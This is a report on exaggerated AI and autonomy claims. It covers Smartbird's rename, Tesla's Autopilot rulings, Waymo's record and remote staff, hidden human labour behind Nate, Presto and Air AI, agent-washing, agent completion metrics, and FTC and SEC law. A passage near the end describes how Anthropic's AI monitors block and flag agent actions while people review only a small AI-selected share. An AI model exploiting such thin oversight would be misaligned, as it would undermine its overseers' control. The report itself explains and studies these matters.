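In June Allbirds changed its name again, to Smartbird, and its shares rose by more than 50% in a morning before falling back. Before the change, the shares had lost most of their April gains, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*. The company still had no customers and had built nothing. But it had hired Nadia Carlsten, who had launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer, so the new name was not the only news investors could react to.

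The word "AI" doesn't explain all of the jump in Allbirds' share price in April, because the company also announced $50 million in financing that day, more than it was getting for its entire shoe business. Investors still paid a remarkably high price for a plan from a company that had made sneakers. The announcement wasn't necessarily AI washing, because Allbirds described a plan and didn't claim to have AI already.

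Investors have rewarded fashionable company names before. In *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There*, Dellinger (2026) compares Allbirds with an iced-tea company whose shares rose by almost 400% after it added "Blockchain" to its name. Two famous cases prove little, since companies whose shares didn't rise after a name change tend to be forgotten. The economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied name changes systematically during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Shares in companies that switched to a "dotcom" name gained about 74% relative to the market in the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the companies did much business online. In China, Wen and Guo found that the companies they counted as AI washing had also been unusually keen to mention blockchain and the metaverse a few years earlier.

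Even a brief rise in its share price can be valuable to a company that needs money. In their second paper, Wen and Guo cite research by Anand and colleagues (2025), who found that exaggerated AI claims cluster just before companies issue new shares. Allbirds, too, sold new shares in the months after its announcement. It had warned investors of "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business. By August that doubt had lifted, according to a filing quoted in Equibles' *BIRD · Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*, because of the sale of the shoe business, cost cuts, and money from new shares and from loans that lenders can convert into shares. Unlike a shopper's enthusiasm for an AI coffee maker, investors' enthusiasm can help make the claim true, because their money can pay for the computers a company has promised, though Smartbird still has to find customers who want to rent them.

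## What does a car sold as self-driving do by itself?

Tesla has sold features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" that a human must supervise at all times. A driver who takes those names literally may stop watching the road. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving features into six levels. The levels differ mainly in who must watch the road and who takes over when the system fails.

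| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, perhaps with no warning |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions | System | System, for example by pulling over |
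| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | System | System |

Autopilot is at Level 2 because it needs constant supervision, as Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025) explains. Full Self-Driving is also at Level 2. At this level, which this report calls driver assistance, the person has to notice the system's mistakes, because the system may not. At Level 3, the person can look away but must be ready to take over on request. A Waymo car is at Level 4, so it has to reach a safe stop by itself if it can't continue.

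The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, so a car could drive perfectly for a month and still be at Level 2. Recent versions of Full Self-Driving can often complete a trip without the driver touching the wheel, and after many such trips a driver will find it hard to stay alert.

### Tesla's names and California's case

Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The advocacy groups Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) complained in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the DMV and the Federal Trade Commission had ignored an earlier request to investigate. They wrote that three Americans had died since then and blamed the deaths on Tesla's misleading claims.

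The DMV, which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, opened an investigation in 2021. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022) objected to both names and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla also described a car that would drive its owner to work, drop them at the entrance and go off to park itself. If the owner didn't name a destination, the car would find one in their calendar. The DMV replied that cars with these features couldn't drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't. (Its later press releases date the accusations to November 2023, but the document against Tesla's dealer license shows that the DMV mailed it on July 28, 2022.)

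Tesla's main defense was that it had told people the truth. It warned on its website that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla says that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing such warnings. It also long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to the system in an airplane, which still needs a pilot, and argued that the DMV had known about both names for years without objecting.

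The warnings are a good response to the claim that owners didn't know they had to pay attention, but a weaker response to the claim that the advertising misled people into buying, because the promise of a car that needs no driver may already have persuaded them. The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the advertising and so couldn't correct it. The airplane comparison is partly fair, but airline pilots get far more training than drivers and usually have longer to react.

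An administrative law judge heard the case on July 21–25, 2025, and issued a proposed decision on November 20. The California DMV adopted the judge's findings on December 16, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Many news reports gave December 16 as the date of the judge's ruling.

Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, which is openly critical of Tesla, quotes the judge's reasoning. The judge thought a reasonable person could conclude from the name "Autopilot" that the system didn't need their constant attention, but did not find the name "unambiguously false". The judge did find "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", though Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally. Tesla also said that the sentence about trips with "no action required" described its plans. The judge pointed out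 that Tesla had written it in the present tense, so readers would have thought the car could already make such trips.

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars, but rejected restitution because the case hadn't established how much money anyone had lost. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before suspending the dealer license. (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) gives the deadline as 90 days, but the DMV's announcement gives it as 60.)

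Tesla avoided the suspension. On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January, it had also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*. Tesla also replaced the $8,000 one-time price of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription.

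Tesla has asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the DMV's order, which it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that the DMV never showed that any California consumers were actually confused. The judge in the DMV case had considered surveys of people who had seen the marketing, but a survey can show how people understand an advertisement without identifying a buyer who acted on it. The court does not seem to have ruled on the lawsuit by early December 2026.

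Customers have also sued over Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a federal judge let thousands of Californians sue together. According to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), the judge reasoned that because Tesla has no independent dealers, almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read about it on Tesla's website. An appeals court threw out that order on October 16, 2026, because the customers couldn't show that all of them had seen the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the claim was false. The case continues, but few people suing alone will pay a lawyer to recover a few thousand dollars.

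Tesla is dropping the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe to help win approval for the system there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

### Do names change how people drive?

The best-known evidence is a survey of about 2,000 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. The drivers heard the names of Level 2 systems without any description of what the systems did. *What's in a Name?* (2020), by IIHS researcher Eric Teoh, reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for any of the other four names. Those four included Cadillac's "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. Six percent thought they could nap while using "Autopilot".

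The drivers were guessing about systems that most of them had never used, but many regular users also said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 42% of Autopilot users said this, compared with 53% of Super Cruise users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The names can't fully explain these differences, because "Super Cruise" sounds less autonomous than "Autopilot". Drivers may learn to relax in a car that lets them take their hands off the wheel, whatever its maker calls it. People who want to relax may also choose such cars.

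In a 2020 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study, researchers introduced the same real system to some people as "AutonoDrive", with a briefing that stressed its abilities, and to others as "DriveAssist", with a briefing that stressed its limits. The "AutonoDrive" group was more likely to overestimate what the system could do. Because the researchers changed the name and the briefing together, the result reflects the marketing as a whole, not the name alone.

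These studies measured beliefs, and there is much less evidence on whether a name by itself makes people look away from the road. Researchers could test this by lending people cars that differ only in the name on the screen and recording where the drivers look.

In a study that the IIHS published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and set off thousands of reminders to pay attention. They soon learned to respond quickly enough to prevent stronger warnings, but they kept doing other things between reminders. The study had too few drivers to establish how common this is, but it suggests that a driver can obey a warning without paying much more attention.

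### What the Benavides jury decided

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the jury held Tesla liable for about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

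The case was about a defective product and inadequate warnings, not false advertising, although Tesla's marketing came up at the trial. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake for obstacles. Tesla replied that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The jury put most of the blame on McGee but evidently thought Tesla should have done more to prevent this kind of mistake. The verdict doesn't establish that the name "Autopilot" caused the crash.

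Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applying that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million.

### Waymo's safety record

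Waymo's cars have no driver who might look at a phone, so the relevant comparison is between its software and human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's claim that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

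Waymo counts crashes that caused a reported injury, whoever was at fault. It estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and traffic data for the same cities, and adjusts for the kinds of roads and neighborhoods where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which US government researchers estimate are about a third of injury crashes. This adjustment favors Waymo, but by a rough calculation, leaving it out would only reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%.

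The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or showing off. A careful, sober driver in a new car would be safer than average too. Still, the average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether replacing ordinary traffic with Waymo's cars would prevent injuries.

The insurer Swiss Re checked an earlier part of Waymo's record using insurance claims, which depend on who was legally responsible. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it is not fully independent, but insurers have good reason to measure claims accurately.

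Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organization, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. At the average American rate, about three people would die over 270 million miles of human driving, which is too few deaths for a reliable comparison.

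Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse dangerous behavior that a court would call negligent in a human driver. In late 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Counts of injury crashes don't include such violations unless someone is hurt.

### The freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to ban it from the state's freeways. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the DMV as calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

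Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo only began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles must come from slower roads. A car can avoid collisions very well in city traffic and still react wrongly to a row of cones at 65 miles per hour, where a mistake could kill a road worker.

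### What Waymo's remote staff do

Waymo's cars can also get help from people. In an ambiguous situation, such as when a lane looks closed, a car can send its camera views and a question to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a route, and the car's software determines whether to follow the suggestion. Waymo says that these workers don't steer or brake. In February 2026, the company told the US Senate that some of them work in the Philippines. That month it said that about 70 were on duty for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars.

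If those figures are right, each worker covers more than 40 cars, so the staff can't be driving them all remotely. But the service still depends on these workers. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put many traffic lights out, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars stopped and blocked traffic. They still qualified as Level 4, which requires the system to stop when it can't continue.

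Remote workers have a smaller role than the people behind some other products sold as autonomous. Their role is also very different from a Tesla driver's, because they help with questions the car has flagged, while a Tesla driver also has to catch mistakes the car hasn't detected.

### What this has done for people who cannot drive

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) doesn't let anyone travel alone who couldn't do so before, because the law and Tesla's own instructions require a licensed driver who can take over. A car like the one in Tesla's old advertisement, whose owner gets in, names a destination and steps out at the door, would greatly increase a blind person's personal autonomy. The supervised system may make driving less tiring for someone with arthritis, and perhaps let an older person keep driving for longer.

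Waymo's cars drive themselves. A blind passenger can order one, make it sound its horn to find it, and travel without depending on a relative. A taxi with a human driver could already make the same trip, so the gain is greatest where drivers have been the problem. The US Justice Department sued Uber in September 2025, alleging that its drivers had refused passengers with guide dogs. A Waymo car has no driver to refuse a dog, but nobody is there to help a passenger to the front door or fold a wheelchair either. Waymo has used human drivers for the vans it has offered to people who stay in their wheelchairs.

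It is not clear how many of Waymo's half a million weekly rides go to people who can't drive. Many passengers could have driven themselves or taken a taxi, and the service covers only parts of some cities. A useful study would follow people with disabilities before and after Waymo arrived and count the trips they couldn't otherwise have made. Researchers should also study how changes to the service affect them. After the freeway ban, a passenger with a driver's license could take their own car to an appointment across Los Angeles, but a blind passenger had to accept a longer ride or find someone else to drive.

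## How much do AI agents and robots sold as autonomous do without people?

Waymo's cars drive themselves, and remote staff answer questions the cars send. Some other products have been sold as autonomous while people secretly did most of the work. Since some AI agents can now finish hours of skilled work alone, buyers need a way to tell them from products that rely on hidden human labor.

### Measuring how much a machine does alone

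The simplest measure is the unaided completion rate, the share of tasks that a system finishes correctly without help. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and fitted a curve to show how the agents' success rate fell as the tasks got longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself may need only ten minutes.

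The length of the tasks that the best agents could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months for six years. Few customers would accept a 50% success rate, however, and the tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long.

How often a person steps in and who checks the result also matter. In an experiment with early-2025 agents on 18 real programming tasks, METR (2025) found that the agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it was, because of problems such as missing tests and poor formatting. An automatic check of whether the code worked would have counted those attempts as successes.

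The same product can have very different success rates depending on whether you count steps or whole tasks. Suppose an agent books business trips, each trip takes ten steps, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the trip and errors are independent, the agent will book only about 35% of trips correctly (0.9¹⁰).

Suppose a clerk watches the agent and corrects every mistake. All 100 trips get booked, with about one correction per trip. The seller can truthfully say that the agent gets 90% of steps right, or that customers receive 100% of their bookings, but the agent would still complete 35% of trips without the clerk.

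Real agents sometimes detect their own mistakes. If this one detected and fixed half of its mistakes, it would get 95% of steps right and book about 60% of trips without help.

### Nate, Presto and Just Walk Out

In three well-known cases, a company's automation seems to have depended on people its customers couldn't see.

| Product | What the company claimed | What others alleged or reported | Outcome |
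|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, a shopping app | Fully automated except for "edge cases" | Effectively 0% automated | Prosecutors charged the founder with fraud in April 2025 |
| Presto Voice, which takes drive-through orders | More than 95% of orders taken without human intervention | Remote workers helped with more than 70% of orders | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order in January 2025, with no fine |
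| Amazon's Just Walk Out, a store without checkouts | Sensors and AI work out what each shopper took; no rate advertised | People reviewed about 70% of purchases in 2022 | Amazon disputes the reports |

Nate promised an app that would let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could make purchases "without human intervention" and raised more than $40 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the checkout forms by hand. They also say that Nate had a dashboard showing its true automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the figure secret. Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him.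 The technology news site The Information reported on the human labor in 2022, three years before the charges, according to Fortune (2025).

In late 2021, Nate's engineers also built simple bots to handle some of the purchases. The bots reduced the manual work, but prosecutors don't count them as the AI that Saniger had advertised. How much AI a product contains therefore doesn't determine how much human help it needs.

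The SEC found that Presto had misled the public by claiming to eliminate human order taking when the vast majority of orders still needed it. After news of its remote workers spread in 2023, the company changed its claim from taking orders without "human intervention" to taking them without intervention by restaurant staff. The difference might not have mattered to a restaurant owner who wanted to save on wages, but it would have mattered a great deal to an investor, because a company that pays people to listen to most orders can't grow as cheaply as one that doesn't.

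The facts are less clear for Amazon's Just Walk Out. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) repeats the report that around 1,000 workers in India manually checked almost three-quarters of transactions. Amazon called such reports "erroneous". It said its reviewers mainly labeled video to train the system, and confirmed only a small minority of shopping visits, when the system couldn't determine what a shopper had taken. A count of all reviews combines labeling that improves the system with checks needed to bill shoppers. The most useful number would be the share of bills that a person completed or corrected before the shopper paid.

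Hidden workers also affect privacy. A Nate customer who thought software was entering their address and payment details was probably giving them to a call center worker.

### Robots with remote operators

In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern tried it, NEO took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset was controlling it from another room, and everything Stern saw it do that day was under remote control.

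1X said openly that it planned to let owners book a remote operator for chores the robot hadn't learned, and to train the robot on recordings of that work. This is a reasonable way to teach a robot, as long as buyers understand that a person may see inside their homes.

At a party in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped operate them remotely. Many guests learned about the remote operators only by asking or from later news reports. The robots' hands and balance were still impressive, but the conversation was not evidence of what their software could do.

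### Air AI

Nate allegedly hid its use of human workers. Air AI, a company in Phoenix, Arizona, sold software that was supposed to replace its customers' sales staff, but allegedly left the customers to do the work themselves.

In a marketing video, Air AI compared its agent with an "Average Rep" who takes vacations, burns out and needs a manager. The company said the agent worked around the clock and "requires zero management", and that a business could "instantly hire 100,000 reps at the tap of a button". It also said the agent could hold phone calls of up to 40 minutes and act on its own in more than 5,000 applications.

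The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company and its three owners in August 2025. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the agent often couldn't place a call, book an appointment, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. To make it work at all, customers had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask. Some customers never got access to it.

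One customer spent months building an agent to answer questions about a few floor plans and arrange meetings for a construction company. It read aloud parts of its script that were meant to be private, hung up on people just after they answered, and made up answers when it had none. He decided he couldn't show it to the company. The agent could do almost none of the work unaided, though a new employee could probably have learned it in a morning.

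Air AI charged $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, and $25,000 to $100,000 for a license to resell the agent to other businesses. It told buyers they could earn far more than they paid, and that one large client could bring in a million dollars a month. It also promised refunds, which the FTC says it rarely paid. In August 2024 one of the owners told customers waiting for refunds that the company was "completely out of cash", but it kept selling licenses.

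The FTC says the business took in roughly $19 million. It puts individual losses at up to $100,000 in its complaint, but at up to $250,000 in its announcement of the case, FTC (2025).

Much of the FTC's complaint is about earnings and refunds, and the agency could have brought that part against a company that doesn't sell AI. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) suggested that the case might be the first consumer protection case over the marketing of AI agents or a claim that AI can replace employees.

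In March 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with an $18 million judgment. Because the defendants couldn't pay that, they would hand over only $50,000, about 0.25% of what the business had allegedly taken. Once a judge signed it, the order would ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about anything else they sell. They settled before trial, so no court had tested the allegations about the software.

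### Agent washing

Gartner popularized the term "agent washing" in 2025 for a kind of AI washing that exaggerates autonomy. Companies rename older products, such as chatbots and scripted automation, as AI agents even though the products can't do what an agent does. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents had real ones. It didn't explain in its announcement how it had counted them, so the figure is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

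A buyer can often detect agent washing by giving the product a task that the seller hasn't prepared for. Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's "agent" to change the delivery address on a sofa that has already left the warehouse. A scripted chatbot will offer a menu or pass the customer to an employee, while a real agent would look up the order, find out which carrier has the sofa, and try to redirect it.

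A scripted product isn't necessarily worse than one that works out the steps each time. If a refund always takes the same three steps, fixed rules will carry them out more predictably and probably more cheaply.

### What agents can now finish alone

The best current figures come from AI companies' measurements of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the tasks researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

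The averages combine very different success rates. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A company that sold an agent for both jobs could advertise only the higher figure.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had learned to stop giving agents tasks they were bound to fail, the completion rate would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved. That probably explains some of the increase, but it's unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers were also delegating longer and more complex work.

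In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote in September that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An AI system judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to release a model.

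They also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce important ideas for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a scale Anthropic uses to measure how much of its own work AI does. Like the levels for self-driving cars, the scale rises with autonomy, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the measured work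 at AL5. The ratings came partly from Claude itself, so they deserve some caution.

AI also does most of the checking at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, one system examines agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. No company could pay people to read everything its agents do on this scale, but "supervised by a human" can then mean that a person sees a tiny fraction of the work, selected by AI.

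METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI assistance was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress. METR could share its main conclusions with readers, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Agents do less well when nobody has defined the task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes leading agents' poor performance on open-ended research as an unsolved bottleneck. An agent sold as able to "do research" might therefore be able to run an experiment but not decide which experiment is worth running.

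### A compiler written by agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, that AI agents had written almost entirely by themselves. Sixteen copies of Claude, working in parallel, produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a usage cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code.

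The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini did a lot of work to support them. He built the system that restarted them and kept them from duplicating one another's work. He found or wrote the tests they used to check their code, and when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he used an established compiler as a reference so that each could look for different bugs.

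The resulting compiler relied on an established one for one part of starting up Linux, and the programs it produced ran slowly. Carlini works for the company that sells Claude, but he published the code, so anyone could test it.

A compiler suits coding agents unusually well because good tests already exist. Scientific software is harder for them because a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* discusses eight projects in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update such programs. The agents could repair and speed up old code, but they couldn't judge whether the science was right, and much of the human work moved from writing code to checking its results.

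### How agents can improve while sellers exaggerate

The trip-booking example also shows how a fairly small gain in reliability at each step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually works. If the agent got 99% of steps right instead of 90%, it would book about 90% of trips alone instead of 35%. Because agents can improve this quickly, a bad experience with one in 2024 is poor evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

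But OpenAI's 46% is equally poor evidence about a sales agent offered to a florist. That agent may use an older or cheaper model, or the seller may have connected a good model badly to the shop's calendar. OpenAI's researchers also know what to delegate and can recognize a bad answer, while the florist may not find out until the morning of a wedding that the agent promised the wrong flowers.

As the technology improves, exaggerated claims also become easier to believe. When Nate raised its money, an investor who knew the technology might have doubted that software could handle every online checkout. Today the same claim sounds ordinary, and Meta's Muse can already handle a purchase up to the point where the user approves it. Strong products can make a weak one seem more credible, and buyers will find it hard to tell them apart without trying the product on their own tasks and counting how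 often a person has to step in.

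## When is a promotional claim about AI unlawful?

Buyers who can't test an AI product have to rely partly on the law to deter misleading claims. The United States has no special test for promotional claims about AI. The FTC applies general consumer protection law to what companies tell customers, while the SEC and shareholders can sue over what companies tell investors. These laws work best against specific claims, such as an accuracy rate, and a company takes much less legal risk with a vague promise, such as making everyone freer.

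### Claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC (1983) explained that a claim is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The claim, or the omission of an important fact, is likely to mislead people. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone actually fell for it.
2. It would mislead people who are acting reasonably. An advertiser isn't responsible for the few who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.
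3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement makes. If reasonable people could understand a sentence in two ways, the seller is liable if either meaning is false. Accurate fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. This is rarely an obstacle, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material, since companies usually advertise things their customers care about.

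Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement. According to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*, they feared that the new test would protect consumers less than the FTC's previous one, which asked whether a claim had a "tendency and capacity to mislead".

The FTC generally ignores puffery, which it describes as obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But the same words can be puffery in one advertisement and a factual claim in another. A company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC disagreed because the company had also made other wild claims around it, and together they suggested that the antenna was better than its competitors. A company that calls its chatbot "magic" is probably safe, but less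 so if it goes on to say that the chatbot never makes mistakes.

### Evidence before advertising

A seller can break the law even if nobody proves its claim false. The FTC's separate policy on substantiation requires sellers to have evidence for a factual advertising claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions tests, the seller must have done those tests. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors including what experts would consider reasonable, what the research would cost, and how much harm a false claim could do. For example, an AI tool that reads X-rays needs more evidence than one that suggests recipes.

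DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". It said customers could "sue for assault without a lawyer", and offered to check a small business's website for violations of hundreds of laws using only the customer's email address. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check its work. The FTC therefore didn't have to establish how good the chatbot was. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence that it does. Today's models are much more capable, but a company that sold one as a robot lawyer would still have to test it first.

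Workado sold software that it claimed could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the software's model could reliably classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. The model correctly identified only about 53% of non-academic text written by AI. It may have done much better on student essays, but an accuracy rate is of little use to buyers unless the seller measured it on the kind of text they will check.

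The order against Workado became final in August 2025. It doesn't require the company to pay anything, but each future violation could cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC.

### Claims to investors

The main US rule against securities fraud prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, such as shares. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information available.

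Shareholders who sue have to prove much more than the FTC does. They must show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it, and that it caused their losses. Courts often presume reliance when the shares trade on a large market, since the price should reflect what the company has said. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or losses. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against the founder of Nate.

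The SEC brought its first cases over AI washing in March 2024, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*. Delphia, a Toronto firm, said it used its clients' data to make its AI smarter so it could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia didn't have the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Because both firms were investment advisers, the SEC could use a stricter law, which bans any untrue statement of material fact in their advertising and doesn't always require proof that they meant to deceive.

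Puffery is a defense here too. If a chief executive says the company is "a leader in AI", a court will probably decide that no reasonable investor would have bought shares because of it.

Forecasts have extra protection under a 1995 law, which Congress passed because it thought that companies were avoiding useful predictions for fear of lawsuits. When shareholders sue a listed company over a forecast, they will usually lose in either of two situations:

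- The company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong.
- The shareholders can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

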